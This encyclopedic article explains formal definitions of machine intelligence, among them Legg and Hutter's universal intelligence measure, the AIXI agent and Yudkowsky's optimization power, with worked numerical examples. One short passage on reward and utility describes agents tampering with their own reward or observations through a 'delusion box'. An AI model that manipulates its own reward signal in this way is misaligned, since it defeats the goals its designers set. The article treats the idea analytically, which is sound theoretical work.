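# Formal definitions of machine intelligence, and whether they require acting in open environments

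## What a formal definition must specify, and what makes an environment open

A formal definition of machine intelligence is an attempt to state mathematically what makes a machine intelligent. The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg score a machine by the reward it earns across all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could calculate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, scores it by how improbably good an outcome it achieves relative to the resources it uses. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be useful. Pei Wang and Bowen Xu base their definition on adaptation with limited knowledge and resources. Some critics think all such attempts fail to capture intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026)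 argue that nobody will ever build the models that thinking in an open-ended world requires.

Hutter and Legg's measure, which dates from the mid-2000s, is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses it to explain artificial general intelligence (roughly a median person's ability at most cognitive tasks) and superintelligence (ability beyond that of large groups of experts in virtually every field). The measure provides a continuous scale on which both terms have a place, though the report says it does not use the measure literally.

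### Why human tests are not enough

Psychologists' intelligence tests work well on people but are hard to apply to machines. An IQ score is a position within a human population, with the average at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, object that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the population of machines changes with every advance in technology, so there is no stable group to rank them against. The test questions are also a problem. Memory tasks and arithmetic once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. A programmer could also combine separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies into a machine that gets a respectable IQ score but is nearly useless for anything else. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that among systems trained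 on huge datasets, one whose training data overlap with the test can outscore a better one whose data do not.

Alan Turing's imitation game has no scores. A machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Critics cited by Legg and Hutter call this a test of humanness, since a machine has to fake typing errors and slowness at arithmetic to pass. Judges have even mistaken a person for a machine, one of them because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

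People want a definition that applies to any machine, whatever its sensors and hardware, and that allows comparison on one scale without assuming anything peculiar to humans. No fact will make one such definition true and the rest false. Chen borrows a standard for this kind of work from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with the word "probability". On Carnap's account, a good replacement for an everyday concept stays close to ordinary usage, is exact, helps scientists find laws and measurements, and is as simple as those other demands allow. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail because nobody means that by the word. Much of the disagreement over formal definitions is about how far to depart from ordinary usage for the sake of exactness.

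### Seventy definitions and one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 informal definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The definitions differ. The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter found three recurring ideas across the list: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these ideas in their own definition, which says that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

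That sentence lists no faculties. Planning, reasoning and learning count only through their results, so an agent that got the same results by means no human possesses would be just as intelligent. The sentence also leaves out the resources an agent uses. Wang's definition, one of those it summarizes, requires the system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, but the summary omits this condition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Legg and Hutter's approach as deliberately non-anthropocentric and cautions that an agent that is highly general in the formal sense need not be socially or institutionally viable.

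### The loop of agent and environment

Turning the sentence into mathematics requires exact meanings for "agent", "environment" and "goal". An agent is a system that receives perceptions and chooses actions. An environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns its perceptions. It can be a large, complex world or something as narrow as a game of tic-tac-toe (Legg and Hutter, 2006, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*). Each perception consists of an observation, which carries information, and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. One perception might be (warm, 1.0) and another (hot, 0.3).

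The environment and the agent take turns, and the environment goes first. After two full rounds the history is o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂, where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. Legg and Hutter write the policy as a set of probabilities, where π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the chance that the agent takes action a₃ after that history. They leave open how the agent arrives at these probabilities, so it could be an algorithm or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

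The environment is likewise a rule, μ, which gives the probability of each next perception given the history up to and including the agent's latest action. The definition includes no physics, space or objects, so two worlds that yield the same perceptions with the same probabilities are mathematically the same environment.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the notation with their Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. A right guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head, so the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

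| Guess | Chance of winning $1 | Chance of winning nothing | Average winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 | 25 cents |
| 1 head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| 2 heads | 1/4 | 3/4 | 25 cents |

For each guess, the probability of winning nothing is the sum of the probabilities of the losing results. A guess of 0, for instance, loses if one head (probability 1/2) or two heads (probability 1/4) come up, so it wins nothing with probability 3/4.

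The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time and ignore the history. If each coin instead lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and exactly one head with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A player who always guesses one head then averages 32 cents a round. A player who counts the heads will eventually notice the bias, switch to guessing two, and average 64 cents from then on. Two is the better guess whenever the chance of heads is above two thirds. With fair coins, the counting player may do slightly worse, if an unlucky run leads them to switch needlessly. Neither policy is best in both environments, which is why the informal definition requires a wide range of them.

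### Reward and utility

Legg and Hutter give the agent its goal through a numerical reward from outside, much as animal trainers use rewards. If a designer built the goal into the agent, each agent would have only one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even dogs and cats lack. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what it must do to collect that reward depends on the environment.

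They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Strictly, they write, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and the most accurate picture would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. Giving the agent control of that system would make the framework meaningless, because the perfect agent would permanently set its own reward to the maximum. They instead made the goal system part of the environment.

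A utility function scores outcomes or histories, and the agent need not receive these scores as a signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines it as assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history. A reward-driven agent is the special case in which the utility of a history equals the latest reward in it. A goal-seeking agent can instead have a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal and 0 at all other times.

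The difference shows when an agent can tamper with what it perceives. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that a reward-driven agent would use it to give itself perfect rewards, and that a goal-seeking agent would also use it if its goal refers only to what it observes. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their well-being, which a pleasant illusion would not improve.

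*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer could run, and it originally maximised reward. With a utility function, the designer has to decide what value to give an unfinished history if the interaction can end permanently. With rewards, no such decision is needed, because a history that breaks off yields no further reward.

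### Kolmogorov complexity

There are infinitely many environments, so no one can give them all equal weight. A definition that adds up an agent's results needs some other rule for how much each environment counts, and Hutter and Legg let simpler ones count for more. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

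Here x is the object, written as a string of bits, p is a program, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros by looping, so the string's complexity is low. A trillion random coin tosses make a string of the same length, but almost certainly no program much shorter than that string can print it.

An environment's complexity is the complexity of its probability rule. The Two Coins Game is very simple because a short program can compute its probabilities, even though no short program could reproduce a long record of actual tosses.

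K depends on the reference machine, but switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute K in general, so anyone using it in practice has to approximate it.

### Four properties of an open environment

The loop fits a coin game as well as it fits a city. Whether a definition requires an agent to cope with an open environment depends on what "open" means, and four properties serve here as a common test for all the definitions:

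1. The agent's actions change what follows.
2. Unfamiliar situations keep arising.
3. Some mistakes are irreversible.
4. The environment contains the agent.

In the Two Coins Game, the player's guess determines who gets the money but does not affect the next toss. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, the agent's action does affect the next round. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the following round whatever it does, and sliding in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k). Over any two consecutive rounds, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident.

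An open environment keeps presenting new things to learn, which is separate from whether the player's actions affect it. A player new to biased coins has something to learn for a few dozen rounds, and then nothing more. If someone kept swapping in coins with different biases, the player would keep encountering something new, but the player's guesses would still have no effect on the coins.

Learning helps an agent less when mistakes are irreversible. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and forfeits it by saying no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots any player who says yes. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and attribute the survival of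 a dim player who said no to "dumb luck".

A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward. Wyeth and Hutter give a numerical example. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has an even chance of permanently ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, an agent that always takes action 1 can expect a total of 1, and one that always takes action 2 can expect 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3. An agent that knows the odds can easily choose between them, but if it has to discover the odds by trying both actions, the interaction may end before it can use what it learns.

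The standard loop also puts the agent outside its environment, and the two interact only through actions and perceptions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. An embedded agent, such as a robot whose computer can overheat, is part of its environment, which computes it and can change it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this by treating the environment as a universal computation that simulates the agent, carrying out each step of the agent's algorithm through its own changes of state. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an embedded agent must also account for other agents that may be following a policy much like its own.

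Papers on "open" environments usually use the word for only some of the four properties, most often novelty. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) calls an environment open when important factors of the learning task change. Its example is a system that monitors a forest for disease. An invasive insect may bring in a disease that nobody had listed, sensors drop out as their batteries run down, and a model trained on summer data has to work in winter. The system only classifies the data it receives, so the example does not address how its actions affect the forest. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes an environment that is "complex, dynamic, and full of unknowns".

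*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) uses a stricter notion of novelty. It defines a system as open-ended if its output keeps surprising an observer but becomes more predictable as the observer sees more of its history. Switching randomly between television channels doesn't qualify, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, require an open environment to have causal relations that vary over time and new problems that keep appearing. By that standard the board game Go is closed, although every move changes what follows. The artificial world they propose as a test also gives agents a body, which their criteria for openness do not require. In one variant the world can destroy the body, but the mind remains outside the world, connected to it through sensors and motors. They also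 report Wang's usage, in which a system is open if nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it. This condition depends on what the designers knew, so a world could meet it for one machine but not for another.

Landgrebe and Smith write of "open-ended, thermodynamically complex and non-ergodic environments". Roughly, a process is ergodic when a long enough stretch of it is a fair sample of everything it does. In a non-ergodic process, even a very long record may misrepresent future behavior, and the process may never return to a state it has left. Their phrase therefore covers irreversibility as well as novelty.

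## Hutter and Legg: reward earned across all computable environments

To turn "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a number, Legg and Hutter had to decide what counts as a goal, how to add up success over time, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each one. They give a reason for each decision.

### From the sentence to the formula

The agent's goal is to collect reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without a goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Reward lets a tester set any goal without rebuilding the agent. But as in experiments on animals, a low score may mean either that the agent failed at the task or that it never found out what the task was.

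Which of two agents does better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has a total of 90 and the second has 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and the second is ahead from then on.

The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward i rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this discount in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 rounds ahead. Any fixed γ sets a horizon like this, and whatever the horizon, some tasks need a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

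Legg and Hutter also considered a discount of 1/i², under which how far an agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age, as they think it roughly does in people. They chose a simpler approach, which admits only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1 and does not discount those rewards. How much speed matters then depends on when each environment gives its rewards, and the definition has no parameter left to set.

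The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it pays up to a dollar a round forever. Two other versions satisfy it. One pays a tenth of a cent per win for a thousand rounds, and the other pays 50 cents for a win in the first round, 25 cents in the second, and half the previous amount in each later round. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head can expect 50 cents from either version. If the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, a player who counts heads can expect nearly 64 cents from the thousand-round version. That player gains little by counting in the halving version, because seven eighths of the money is gone after three rounds. Both versions belong to the set of environments, so the definition gives credit for both quick results and slow learning.

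Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible, because they see flexibility as the main advantage people have over specialised programs. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. But some conceivable probability rules have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable ones, and they see nothing in known physics that falls outside this class. The restriction applies only to the probabilities, so events such as coin tosses can still be random.

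The last decision is how to weight the environments. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An answer of 58 is marked wrong on an IQ test, although it also fits the four numbers. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of what people already count as intelligence, so they want a weighting under which agents that use it do better on average.

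An environment μ therefore gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. One full of intricate detail is still easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, regardless of how easy it is to earn reward there.

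Besides keeping the sum finite, the weights let Legg and Hutter answer an objection from Edmonds, who argued that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem says that every method does equally well on average over all possible problems if they are counted equally. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to them because they count the problems unequally. That is correct, but it makes much of their argument depend on the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious effort but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Like K, the weights also depend on the reference machine.

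The four decisions together give the formula for universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for universal intelligence, and π is the agent's policy. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of those environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ on average. Each environment's weight is multiplied by the agent's expected reward there, and Σ adds up the results across E. The weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

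Suppose three environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the third environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earns 0.5 in the first, 0.4 in the second and nothing in the third scores 0.0625 + 0.0125 = 0.075, about 77 times as much.

### AIXI and the ordering behind the measure

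The measure came last. Hutter first designed an agent, AIXI, and then an ordering of agents with AIXI at the top. He and Legg later turned the ordering into a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in a single line:

aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

In this version the agent moves first in each round and lives for a fixed number of rounds.

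| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The current round and the last round of the agent's life |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward in round k |
| q | A program that plays the part of the environment |
| ℓ(q) | The length of that program in bits |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) | The perceptions that the reference machine U produces when it runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ |
| Σ_{oₖrₖ} | Add up over every perception possible in round k |
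| max_{aₘ} | Take the value of the best action in round m |
| arg max_{aₖ} | Choose the action in round k that has the highest value |
| := | "is defined as" |

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum collects every program that would produce a given history of perceptions in response to a given series of actions, and weights each program by a factor that halves with every added bit of length. Every history begins with what has actually happened, so AIXI learns by eliminating programs that don't reproduce the past. The bracket adds up the future rewards in each history. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the last round to the present, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the agent's best action at each step. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes its opponent will make the most damaging move instead of averaging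 over the possible moves. Each program is deterministic, but a weighted collection of them can represent a noisy environment.

Suppose only two programs are possible and two rounds remain. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right, and a 5-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If AIXI starts with left, it earns 2 under the 3-bit program. Under the 5-bit program it earns 0, switches to right, and then earns 1. The weighted total is 2/8 + 1/32 = 9/32. Starting with right gives 1/8 + 2/32 = 6/32, so AIXI presses left. If it receives no reward, only the 5-bit program fits that result, so AIXI presses right in the second round.

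The actual equation covers every program, and no computer can evaluate it. Hutter describes AIXI as only "limit-computable", which means a computer could keep revising its guess at the right action and eventually stop changing it, but nobody could tell in general when it had reached the final answer.

The ordering appears in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward, weighted as in AIXI, is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI maximises this expectation after every history, so no policy can rank above it. If each of two policies does better than the other after some histories, neither ranks higher. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) gave a first short account of the numerical measure, Υ. Υ depends only on the reward an agent can expect from the start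 of its life, and because it is a single number, any two agents can be compared.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines both AIXI and universal intelligence using a single "mixture environment", which combines all the environments according to their weights. AIXI is the best policy in that mixture, and an agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect there, so AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter built the ordering to reflect AIXI's equations, so this result doesn't independently confirm either idea. Genewein and colleagues point out that other agents can earn more than AIXI in particular environments, but none can earn more on the weighted average.

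### Ranking simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter instead argue for a ranking of a few agents simple enough to reason about.

An agent that acts at random scores close to the bottom. It earns some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it exploits no regularity, however obvious. Only an agent that was trying to fail would score lower. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but its overall score is low because chess has a small weight, since its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in any other environment.

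Legg and Hutter rank both below a very basic learner. This agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each combination of observation and action it has met. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game to Deep Blue, but it can improve in any environment where the right action depends on the latest observation.

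The basic learner fails in an environment with two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In round k, the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the agent's last two actions differed, so the best policy is to alternate. The basic learner cannot discover this because its table does not include its previous action. A second learner can, because its table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter rank the second learner higher because it can adapt to everything the first can and more. They claim only that this is true in general. The second learner's larger table takes longer to fill, so the simpler learner could still do better in environments that give most of their reward early.

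Both learners consider only the next reward, which is a handicap on the playground slide, where climbing pays nothing until the agent slides down a round later. Counting from round 1, the rewards are:

| Round | Always resting | Climbing and sliding in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/128 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/512 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/64 |
| All rounds | 1/16 | 1/3 |

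Each reward for resting is half the one before, so 1/32 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/16. Each reward for sliding is a quarter of the one before, so 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … adds up to 1/3, the most any policy can earn. The third learner in Legg and Hutter's ranking keeps the two-step memory and usually picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the next two rounds, so it can accept a round without reward to slide in the next.

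The example illustrates planning better than learning, because three quarters of the 1/3 comes from the first slide, in round 2. An agent that needed ten rounds to learn how the slide works could collect only about a thousandth of the total afterwards. Looking ahead greatly helps an agent that already knows how the slide works. Learning is more useful in environments that spread their rewards more evenly, such as the thousand-round coin game.

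It is unclear how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments. They are unsure about complex ones, because much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

### The case for judging by results

Most intelligence tests are static. They set one-off problems and measure what a person already knows and can do, so a quick learner with little schooling may score poorly. Legg and Hutter prefer dynamic tests, in which an examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt, so that the result depends on how the person adapts. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they take a lot of the examiner's time and leave more room for bias. When the test is for machines, a program can be the examiner, and in the formula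 the environment has this role. Because they prefer dynamic tests, Legg and Hutter also object to tests in which a machine only predicts sequences and its answers change nothing.

Legg and Hutter also defend using a definition that can't be turned directly into a test, by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, and no one can check a sequence for every regularity. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather define intelligence as strongly as possible and then look for better tests. A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of environments and use a measure of complexity that is computable because it takes running time into account.

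Legg and Hutter define intelligence without regard to what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block attacked definitions of this kind by imagining a machine that converses like a person but only looks up its replies in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. If a table succeeds in a huge range of environments, it is intelligent by their definition. This is a large concession, because a large enough finite table of AIXI's choices would score as close to AIXI as anyone liked. Rewards add up to at most 1, so those beyond some distant round hardly matter. Anyone who thinks that such a table has no intelligence has a reason to reject the definition, and Legg and Hutter offer no argument to change that person's mind. They claim instead that engineers want a machine with these abilities.

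John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar problem about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, and people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle held that neither the man nor a computer running such rules understands anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers performance in every well-defined situation. If understanding has no measurable effect, it is irrelevant to their purpose. They say the same of consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. They think creativity would considerably affect how well an agent adapts.

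Other researchers, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, want a definition to include efficiency. Kurzweil describes intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call such conditions either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computation are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally measure intelligence as ability divided by the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

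Hutter and Legg still consider efficiency an aim of research, and their measure rewards learning from little data, but the formula doesn't include computing time. The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long a turn lasts, so an agent that needed a century for each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves in a millisecond. The argument that limits on computation are superfluous works for comparing machines that someone has built and run. It doesn't help with choosing what to build, because nobody can run the agent with the highest score.

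### The theory since

In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook for late undergraduates, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) gather two decades of results. They call AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour, and they include programs that approximate it. One approach replaces the set of all programs with a smaller family of predictors that a computer can average quickly, and samples possible futures at random instead of searching them all. An early agent of this type learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

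Even people who work on the theory disagree about how far approximation can go. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues that steadily improving such programs will eventually produce practical artificial general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues are more reserved. They point out that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in intelligence, and that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine.

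They do see a connection with large language models. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, so training a model to predict internet text resembles, within limits, AIXI's search for short programs. Adding explicit planning to such a predictor would bring it closer to AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues consider these arguments incomplete. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished model, because AIXI is a method of learning. It is fairer to compare AIXI with a model's architecture and training procedure, or to compare the finished model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

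Theorists have changed parts of the design. AIXI predicts every observation and reward, then plans with those predictions. The agent AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, has no model of the environment and directly predicts its return, the total reward over a set number of coming rounds. In the most general version of their theory, Wyeth and Hutter drop reward, so that environments produce only observations and a utility function scores the history. They guarantee a best policy only if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the score only slightly. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might be able to press a button once, scoring n/(n + 1) if it presses in round n and zero if it never does. Pressing one round later would always score higher, but waiting forever would score zero.

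Claims about AIXI's performance have become more modest. In 2007 Legg and Hutter cited a proof that AIXI converges to the best possible behaviour in any environment where a general agent can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites later results showing that, with some initial weights, AIXI never acts optimally. Catt presents an agent called Inq that acts partly at random and provably approaches the best achievable performance in a very general class of environments, which no deterministic agent can do. However, the exploration this requires leads Inq into traps.

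On its face, the definition covers three of the four properties of an open environment. The set E includes environments that the agent's actions change, ones that keep producing unfamiliar situations, and ones where some mistakes can't be undone, as well as many with none of these features. The definition leaves out the fourth property because the agent in the formula is separate from its environment.

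## Yudkowsky: how improbably good the outcome is, for the resources used

Yudkowsky's measure can score a single outcome in one world, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula sums an agent's results over every computable environment. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue cannot predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, generalizes from this example and identifies a powerful mind by the outcomes it brings about, which it prefers and which chance would almost never produce. His measure, optimization power, expresses in bits how rarely chance would do as well.

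### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and a measure over outcomes, which gives the share of the whole space that any group of them takes up. If the outcomes are finite in number, counting them will do. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good as x)

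Suppose a machine has twelve on/off switches, and so 2¹² = 4,096 possible settings. An agent that wants the machine to run fast chooses the fourth-fastest setting. Four settings, including the chosen one, are at least that fast. They make up 4/4,096, or 1/2¹⁰, of all the settings, so the agent has shown 10 bits of optimization power.

| Setting achieved | Settings at least as fast | Share of all settings | Optimization power |
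|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |
| Fourth fastest | 4 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2,048th fastest | 2,048 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Slowest | 4,096 | 1 | 0 bits |

Each further bit halves the target, and 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. An agent that flips the switches at random averages about 1.4 bits, so a small score means little.

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts would leave the car without air conditioning. The Corolla therefore represents an enormous amount of optimization, even though better cars are possible. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could calculate this amount and treats the definition as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

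The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky gives a reason in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008): adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change its choices, so average utility is no use for comparing agents that want different things. These changes don't affect how rare the agents' outcomes are, so rarity can be compared. Ranks are not enough when an agent has to gamble, so Yudkowsky then uses a utility function and measures the share of possible plans with an expected utility at least as high as that of the agent's plan.

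### Finding out what the agent wants

After any thirty coin tosses, one can imagine a mind that wanted exactly the resulting sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that, more generally, any behaviour optimizes something if there is no limit on the preferences one may assume.

Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Naming the desired sequence of tosses takes thirty bits, as many as reporting the tosses, so imagining a mind that wanted that sequence doesn't shorten the description. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads". Talk of goals becomes useful when the same outcome keeps occurring even though disturbances change how it is reached.

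*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies a related idea. The better a decision can be predicted by assuming that it optimizes a utility function, the more it counts as directed at that function. This measures how well a goal explains behaviour rather than how much the behaviour achieves.

A high score is also weaker evidence of a mind than it seems. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller account from October 2008, imagined a case where we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer being present, even though a result that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

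### From optimization power to intelligence

One reader objected that, on this view, a man becomes less intelligent as soon as his limbs are amputated. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes, he must be very intelligent. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as optimization power with two more conditions.

Yudkowsky proposed measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used, or by asking how much earlier design work it took to build something that gets the same result with as few resources. His main example is natural selection, which has produced butterflies that no engineer can match. He still calls it stupid, because it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and human engineers are catching up in far less time and with far fewer organisms.

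The definition also requires breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could act only on the chessboard, whereas Kasparov could have won by kicking the computer off the table if the rules had allowed it.

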